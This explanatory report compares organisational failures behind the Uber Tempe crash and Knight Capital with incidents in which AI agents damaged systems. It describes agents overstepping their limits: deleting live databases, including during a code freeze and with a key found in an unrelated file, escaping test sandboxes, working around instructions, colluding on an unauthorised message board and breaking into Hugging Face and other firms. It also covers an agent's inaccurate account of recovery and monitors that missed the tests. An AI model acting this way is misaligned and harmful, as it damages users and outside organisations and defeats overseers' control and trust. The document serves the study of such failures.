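The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise make the car stop violently. During that second, Uber relied on the operator. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the software would only slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

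The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

The immediate errors were the operator's inattention and the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. These errors led to a death because of four decisions that Uber's managers had made or failed to make.

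Uber had let the car run without the emergency braking that Volvo had built into it. Volvo's system could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies explained that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of how the pedestrian might have moved before the car hit her. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a reason to want a good result, but a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK also found that the car either missed a dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly. Engineers were able to resolve the conflict after the crash. Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system had priority, and it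 resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's braking switched on.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. A driver is less likely to watch television with a colleague in the next seat, though the second operator might also have missed the pedestrian, since that person's main job had been to record events on a laptop. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators, so competition had evidently not forced every developer to make the same cut.

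The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and nobody who worked solely on safety management. The head of operations, whose department ran the tests, also had the duties of a safety manager. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts trouble when one person is responsible for both something easy to count, such as test driving, and something hard to measure, such as safety.

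Finally, Uber had no effective way to counter inattention. People tend to watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them, so it knew about the problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

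The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department provided weak oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, and developers did not have to send the federal road safety agency a safety self-assessment.

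This ranking puts the person nearest to the crash first, so it has the same drawback as Wang and colleagues' rule for labelling AI incidents. Uber's design depended on a person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, and research had long shown that people do this badly. A more conscientious operator would probably have prevented this crash, but the same risk would have remained whenever another operator was distracted.

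The NTSB's reference to safety culture explains little. The agency inferred the poor culture largely from the missing plan, the weak supervision and Uber's inconsistently applied policies, so the term mostly summarises those failures. The cut to one operator is better evidence because Uber gave its reason for removing that safeguard, which was partly to test more cars. Neither investigation records a clearer case of a firm giving up a control to increase output.

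### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Knight's router, SMARS, had the same basic flaw as an AI agent with a production key, because it could do far more than its task required. It needed to fill 212 orders but could trade billions of dollars of shares. Like an instruction in an agent's prompt, Knight's $2 million limit showed what the firm wanted but did not block anything. The SEC's rule requires the control to act immediately before an order reaches the market. The equivalent for an agent is a cap that the database enforces regardless of what the agent decides.

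Neither firm made sure someone would stop the system in time. Knight's staff watched the losses grow but had no instructions to disconnect it. Uber assigned an operator, but she had other duties and little supervision, and the company had removed the automatic braking that might have stopped the car if she failed to. A firm that asks an engineer to approve hundreds of an agent's requests relies on the same kind of vigilance, and the testers in Anthropic's study became less vigilant over a session.

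Knight's system is less comparable to AI agents when it comes to testing. The same setting on the same server would have triggered Knight's fault every time, so a test of Power Peg in 2005 could have found it. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, and it can combine tools in ways that nobody has tried. Firms should still test agents, but passing a test guarantees less. Uber's software is a closer match to an AI agent, since it had to interpret unpredictable surroundings and its developers expected it to make mistakes.

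Uber's software had a single task. It could steer, accelerate and brake on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, so engineers could list most of the ways it might hurt someone. That list would be much longer for an agent with a company's email, code and cloud credentials. Limits are also harder to define for agents. A broker can add up the value of its orders and cap the total, but an agent's commands have no comparable measure, since a single command may delete one temporary file or a whole database.

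Knight's regulator also already had a rule on automated access and could punish the firm for breaking it. No general equivalent requires a booking firm to cap what its agent can delete, or its chief executive to certify the cap. Such a rule might help, but Knight had been subject to one for more than a year when it failed, and its chief executive had relied on reviews that did not check the right thing. Certifying an AI agent's limits would be of little use unless someone had first tried to make the agent exceed them.

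### Open investigations of AI companies

By late 2026, US officials had begun using their powers to compel evidence from companies that build AI agents. Most of the state inquiries began after July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

State attorneys general moved first. In early August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They also told the company to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated the state's consumer protection laws. The subpoena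 defines "OpenAI" to include its officers and board members (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), so the company may have to produce records of what its directors knew.

California opened its own investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details about the security of its models, Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when California cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, so California can also check OpenAI's conduct against it. Delaware, which had also approved the restructuring, served its own investigative subpoena, Baker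 reported on 2 November 2026 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

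Members of a US Senate subcommittee also sent letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Unlike a subpoena, a letter cannot compel answers.

Two other state actions involving OpenAI are easy to confuse with these, but neither is about how much access it gives its agents. Several states had already subpoenaed the company in June over possible harm to users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). In October, a group of attorneys general sued it for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

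As of early December 2026, the investigations of safety incidents appeared to be open, and no findings had been published. The accusations that accompanied them are not evidence of what went wrong. Alabama's attorney general, for instance, alleged a "complete lack of oversight" in the statement announcing the subpoena, before OpenAI had handed over the documents. Politics may also affect which companies come under scrutiny. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected disproportionate attention from the government, and Curi saw the FTC's demand for testimony as apparent confirmation.

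Investigators could nevertheless learn things from the documents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own incident reports may omit. Test plans and access records would show who decided what a model could reach, and whether anyone had proposed a narrower limit. Messages between staff might show whether people noticed warnings like the 97 emails at Knight, and whether a deadline affected the decision to go ahead. The FTC could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers wrote to each other. Testimony could establish whether anyone was responsible for halting a test.

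The public may not see much of this. In a consumer protection case, investigators can determine whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly without finding out why a control was missing. A company may also settle, as Knight did, based on a short set of findings that it neither admits nor denies. The SEC published its order 14 months after Knight's losses, and the NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the Tempe crash. At that pace, findings about the July 2026 break-in would appear between September 2027 and March 2028.

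## Incidents at firms that use AI agents

When an AI agent damages a firm's live systems, outsiders usually learn about it from a founder's post, a supplier's blog or employees who talk to a reporter. These accounts are most useful where opposing sides agree. They tend to agree about what the agent could access, but less about who should have restricted that access.

### Replit and SaaStr

Replit sells a platform with an AI agent that writes programs from customers' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for companies that sell software by subscription, was testing the agent and posting about the results. Fortune reported that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during the test.

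The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the live database still accepted the agent's commands.

Replit's platform let an agent working on the development version of a program also change the production database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that this "should never be possible". Nobody seems to have decided to give the agent this access. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change code. Researchers have since recreated the shared-database set-up in experiments.

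Lemkin got his data back, although the agent had told him that restoring it would not work. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but this is weak evidence of the cause. A language model that has to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this one had just been wrong about the recovery.

One man's experiment is weak evidence of how large firms supervise their agents. It does show how much an agent's access can depend on the supplier's default settings, since other customers who accepted the same set-up presumably gave the agent the same access. Masad had little choice but to accept responsibility, because Replit had built both the agent and the environment it worked in, and the only other party he could have blamed was the customer.

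### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS hosted the database on Railway, a cloud provider.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task on staging when it encountered a mismatched credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every kind of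 operation, including deleting production volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume with one command in nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at the rental firms to collect cars they had reserved, but the firms no longer had any record of the reservations. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

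Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree about the command, the key and the missing confirmation step, but disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer key.

Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every key therefore had full rights. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers keys for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS had an account-wide key. He conceded that the page for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

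Crane was wrong that narrower keys didn't exist, but a narrower key might not have helped him. The Daily WTF, a website about software mistakes, points out that even a project key could do anything within its environment, so a key for changing web addresses in production could also delete production volumes. The narrower key would have limited the possible damage to one environment instead of the whole account, but the live database was in that environment. To follow least privilege, PocketOS needed a key that could only manage domains, and Railway didn't offer one.

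Railway had a control that would have prevented the loss, but it applied only to people. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel the deletion during that time. When a program sent the same request, Railway erased the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the system to carry out their commands. That was reasonable when an engineer had written each script and knew what it would delete. An agent writes its commands as it works, so nobody had considered this command before Railway received it.

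Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway also kept separate backups in case a data centre failed, and it used these to restore the data. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored everything within 30 minutes of finding out. But Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later its staff still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Most of the disruption therefore seems to have come from the delay in reaching someone who could use the existing backups.

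PocketOS shares responsibility for that disruption because its own most recent usable backup was three months old. A nightly backup stored with another company would have limited its losses to a day of bookings at most, whatever Railway did.

Some coverage was also out of date. Crane announced the recovery on 26 April, but *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), an article by the security research firm IANS, still reported on 4 May that significant gaps in the data remained. Damage estimates based on such articles will be too high.

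Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no reply from either. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems, and its advice that a person should approve privileged operations. PocketOS had also given the agent written rules for the project, but none of this stopped the command. Crane's post does not establish whether the advertised guardrail was on, or whether it covered requests sent to another company's servers. He mentions that a Cursor employee had admitted to a critical bug in December 2025, but that bug was in a different feature, which is supposed to keep the agent from acting while it plans.

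*Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collects the views of security executives, most of whom work at companies that sell protection against this kind of accident. One of them, John Gallagher of Viakoo, said PocketOS had consciously taken a risk to save time and money, and asked why else it would put an agent in charge of a production database. Neither company's account supports this. Crane had assigned the agent to the staging environment, and he says he would never have stored the key if he had known what it could do.

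The more likely cause is that no firm had both the knowledge and the opportunity to prevent the accident. Railway knew what the key could do but didn't know that Crane had left it where an agent could read it. Crane could have removed the key but didn't know it was dangerous. Cursor supplied the program that found and used the key, but could not control what Railway would accept.

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, including one that a program requests, and also delays deleting the backups. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," and said he would go on using AI every day.

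### Amazon's interruption of December 2025

Amazon develops and sells coding agents, and uses them on its own systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that one of these agents had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December. Engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

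The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Kiro therefore inherited its operator's access, as coding agents on developers' laptops do. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval before making the changes, although AWS would normally require it.

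Amazon confirmed the interruption but disputed its cause and importance. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured AWS role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The spokesperson did not say whether the engineer had switched those requests off or had approved the deletion.

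Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production and gave staff more training. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule also covers access by agents. Requiring a second engineer to approve each destructive command would ensure that they see the command to delete the environment, which they might not see if they only approve access once, at the start of a task.

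The two sides also disagree about whether a second incident affected AWS. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two production outages in which engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

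Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro, because it earns money from the tool and had set its own employees a target for using it every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and employees who dislike a target may be quick to blame the tool. Amazon's internal review of the interruption would probably settle much of the argument, but The Stack found that only about one AWS incident a year leads to a full public post-mortem.

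### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Less than three weeks after that exchange, Amazon was arguing with the Financial Times again, this time about its shopping website. The newspaper reported four high-severity incidents in a single week. Two were especially damaging. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March many could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, and Amazon lost a further 6.3 million orders. The figures for lost orders come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised.

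According to the same documents, Amazon's coding assistant, Q, contributed to the first outage, and the second resulted from a change to production that someone made without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shops, used part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to discuss the outages. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The trend went back to the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. According to documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell also acknowledged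 that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and that none had involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had allowed one team's mistake to spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

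The correction addresses only the claim that AI-written code caused that week's outages. The deleted line was about incidents over more than half a year and changes made with AI assistance, whether or not AI wrote the code. Whoever deleted the line may have done so because the finding was embarrassing or because it was exaggerated. Even if the trend was real, its timing can't show that AI caused it, because Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January.

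Together, Amazon's statement and the leaked documents suggest that AI was not the main cause of the damage. If Q contributed to the outage on 2 March and only one incident involved AI, then the outage on 5 March, which lost about fifty times as many orders, did not involve AI. Somebody changed production without the required approval and Amazon's systems did not block the change, so an agent with the same access could have done the same thing.

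Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers must record each change to those systems in an internal approval tool, have two people review it and pass automated checks based on the company's reliability rules. Treadwell described this as "controlled friction" and called it temporary. He also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents.

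The reset explains some of the confusion about the role of senior staff. The Financial Times had reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve changes made with AI. Amazon denies this. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* includes both the denial and the terms of the reset, which are compatible because the extra reviews depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on the engineer's rank or use of AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nonetheless presents senior review of AI-assisted changes as Amazon's response and recommends that other firms adopt something similar.

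A rule based on the importance of the system is better than a rule about AI. It would have covered the change on 5 March, which a rule about AI would have missed, and it lets engineers work quickly where a mistake would do little harm. But it needs reviewers, and Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon has been laying off the people who would have to do the reviewing.

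### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon's defence of Kiro has some merit, because a person using the same role could have deleted the same environment. A narrower role would have stopped either of them. Amazon identified this missing control and added a different one.

The word "user" is a problem because it suggests that only the engineer was at fault. If the role had broader permissions than expected, nobody at Amazon had compared its permissions with what was expected, and the engineer may have had no reason to do so. Amazon has not said who designed the role, who assigned it, or who decided that an agent could use it without a second person's approval. Its remedies imply that the fault was wider than one engineer, because mandatory peer review changes how the organisation works. In its March correction about the shopping website, Amazon admitted that its systems had let a user's error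 spread.

Amazon also hasn't shown that the incident was "not AI error." The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible, but Kiro chose to delete the environment. A careful engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair first. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. To support these claims, Amazon would have to publish how many changes its engineers make with and without agents, and how many of each go wrong.

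Suppliers make a similar argument about their customers. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a key with full permissions, which places the mistake with PocketOS. This can be a fair way to divide responsibility between two companies, since Railway did not choose where Crane kept his keys. But a customer has fewer ways to be careful if the supplier offers no suitable key. Railway changed its system within days, and Tom's Hardware read its explanation as admitting some blame.

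Amazon can't divide responsibility in this way because it made the agent, ran the cloud service, set the permissions and employed the engineer. Amazon is responsible whichever of these was at fault, so an outsider learns from the phrase "user error" only which part of the company Amazon would prefer to discuss. The NTSB also put the person nearest to the accident first in its findings on the Tempe crash, but it went on to list what Uber had failed to do.

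Quinn judges Amazon more harshly and thinks it defends its products more energetically than its engineers. He can't recall AWS ever publicly demanding a correction to coverage of an ordinary outage, yet Amazon published two within three weeks when the coverage mentioned AI. Quinn is a columnist who had no access to Amazon's internal reviews, and he accepts that outages of this kind are not unusual for a large company. But his point about blame matters in practice, because engineers who expect to be blamed for an agent's mistake have a reason not to report near misses, and a firm that doesn't hear about near misses can't correct the permissions that caused them.

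### What case reports leave out

These cases became public for reasons mostly unrelated to how dangerous the access was. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Lemkin was already describing his experiment online. Amazon's interruption in December prompted no customer inquiries, and the public learned of it because employees talked to a newspaper. A similar accident at a firm with discreet staff and a good backup would probably have stayed private.

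These reports therefore don't show how often broad access leads to harm. Railway's customers had been using agents for some time before April 2026, and until then any of them with a powerful key within an agent's reach ran the same risk as PocketOS. One deletion among a hundred such customers would be alarming, but if there were a hundred thousand, a manager who had accepted the risk in exchange for faster work might defend the decision. The reports also leave out deletions that a narrow key or an attentive engineer prevented, so researchers can't use them to measure how well those controls work.

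These cases show even less about what managers knew beforehand. Crane says he didn't know what his key could do, which is probably true, but he wrote this after a disaster and after contacting lawyers. The AWS employee who called the outages foreseeable did so after they happened, and didn't say whether anyone had warned a manager. Treadwell's admission about missing safeguards is the best evidence in any of these cases of what a senior manager knew. He made it in March 2026, months into the trend, so it can't show whether he knew about the gap when Amazon's engineers began using the tools or learned of it from the outages.

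## Incidents inside AI companies' own research

AI companies also run agents on their own systems, sometimes with safeguards switched off to measure what a new model can do. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of their own mistakes, so outsiders know more about who noticed what than they do in the Replit or Amazon cases. But the companies chose which questions to answer.

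### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates when its staff noticed parts of the incident.

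In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for each other. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or whether it could have stopped the work, and mentions no rule that required the team to report what it saw. The company already had a plan for AI safety incidents, but started adding specific instructions on misbehaving models only after the break-in.

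On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board and trying to move through the network. They advised that stopping the run "was not required". Somebody could presumably have stopped it, but OpenAI does not say who, or what standard the on-call staff applied. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, and they may not have known how far the agents had got. Agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service the day before, but by OpenAI's account its staff found evidence of this only in July.

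That service failed late on 4 July because the agents had overloaded it. Staff who investigated the next day discovered that agents had taken control of it, and they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders of this response. Yet one group of staff had seen the board in May and another had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders used their authority to repair a security flaw, but they did not know that agents had been cooperating for weeks.

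Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person had to check first. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The tests again ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI used monitors to check the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors did not cover these tests.

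Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. A second security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, eight weeks after the first sighting, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two events. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

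Unlike staff at Knight Capital, who generally did not read the warning emails, OpenAI's on-call staff read the warning, investigated it and correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. More alerts would not have helped unless somebody had also been instructed to act on them.

In July OpenAI also paused access to a long-running internal model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company could therefore withdraw a model that misbehaved, but it made no decision to do so in the ExploitGym case in May and June.

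### What the two reports leave out

OpenAI's investigators had access to the company's logs and staff, and had help from the security firm CrowdStrike. Their report describes the agents' actions almost hour by hour, but it covers the decision of 27 June in one sentence, without giving reasons. OpenAI says that the report concentrates on technical lessons and that the company is still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. Alderson, a technology blogger, calls the timeline damning. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but the accompanying post, published the same day, says they "should have" and lists weak escalation among the causes.

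OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises and talked to nine researchers, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

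The outside researchers investigated the agents. They and OpenAI agreed to exclude the safeguards, the company's own investigation, its planned fixes and the events of May. The agreed period included 27 June and 5 July, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. Asking about the staff's reasoning was not part of the researchers' job, and OpenAI's own investigators, who had full access, did not publish it. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and open the worst to deeper investigation, with the agents' motives as a central question. Those investigations should give the same attention to the motives of the people supervising the agents.

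OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that some of their drafting choices were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. They found no sign that it had lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed.

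*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. But in the outside report, Wijk and colleagues write that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target. The agents understood this limit and worked hard to get around it, so clearer wording alone would probably not have prevented the break-in.

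Outsiders later found activity that neither report covers. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, cites a September report by Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. OpenAI's August report covers one incident and is not a full list of what its agents did that spring.

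The staff's reasons are unavailable, so critics have offered their own explanations. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), Helen Toner blames companies for moving too fast to do things well. Toner left OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting an attempt to remove its chief executive. Restarting the tests after two days could reflect haste or an honest belief that the rebuilt service was safe. Neither report shows that a deadline influenced either decision. The separation of knowledge between teams is a better-supported explanation, because OpenAI itself describes it. It also resembles what Vaughan found at NASA.

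### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real organisations. All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI companies. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

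Neither company knew about this until late July, though the earliest of the three cases dated from April. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, found worrying records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. But for six months there had been no equivalent of OpenAI's June alert, because Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished. It concedes that it could have checked the internet connection before the tests, watched the logs during them or read the records more thoroughly afterwards.

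A lack of money or staff does not explain this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security drive that began in April, in which the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. The drive "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It focused on systems that held the company's models and its customers' data. The test environments contained nothing of value to Anthropic, and the people at risk were outsiders. This is what we would expect if firms take less care when the losses fall on other people. But Anthropic's staff may simply not have realised that anyone was at risk, since the company writes that a test full of fictional companies can look harmless.

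In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its targets as part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim after further experiments. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. It still believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet. The cases therefore involve both a model error and a governance failure, and preventing either might have protected the outside organisations.

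Meta's account is much less detailed. On 5 August, the company confirmed a press report that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The original report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. This immediate cause is fairly certain, because it agrees with Anthropic's account of its own cases and Irregular has admitted that it "unintentionally" gave models internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

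The statement leaves unclear who at Meta should have checked Irregular's work. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised this issue in a letter and questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Even if a company is right to blame its contractor for a mistake, it still has to decide how it will detect future mistakes.

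OpenAI and Google had incidents in Irregular's environments too. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a fictional target in its case shared its name with a real website. Google's models broke into three companies in May and stopped each time after working out that the target was real. Google knew about the break-ins by July but did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. It argued that its models had done no harm.

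Four competing companies relied on one contractor to keep their models off the internet. Hiring an outside tester gives a developer a more independent assessment and a wider range of tests, but each side may assume that the other has checked the connection. PocketOS and Railway had a similar problem with a powerful key, although neither company's business was testing dangerous software.

### The case for lowering safeguards

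OpenAI and Anthropic both defend testing with safeguards lowered, and their main argument is sound. Public models come with filters that block dangerous requests. A developer that tests with the filters on measures the filters instead of the model, so it could underestimate the model's hacking ability and release it with too little protection. Anyone who got past the filters could then use the model's full ability, which the developer had not measured.

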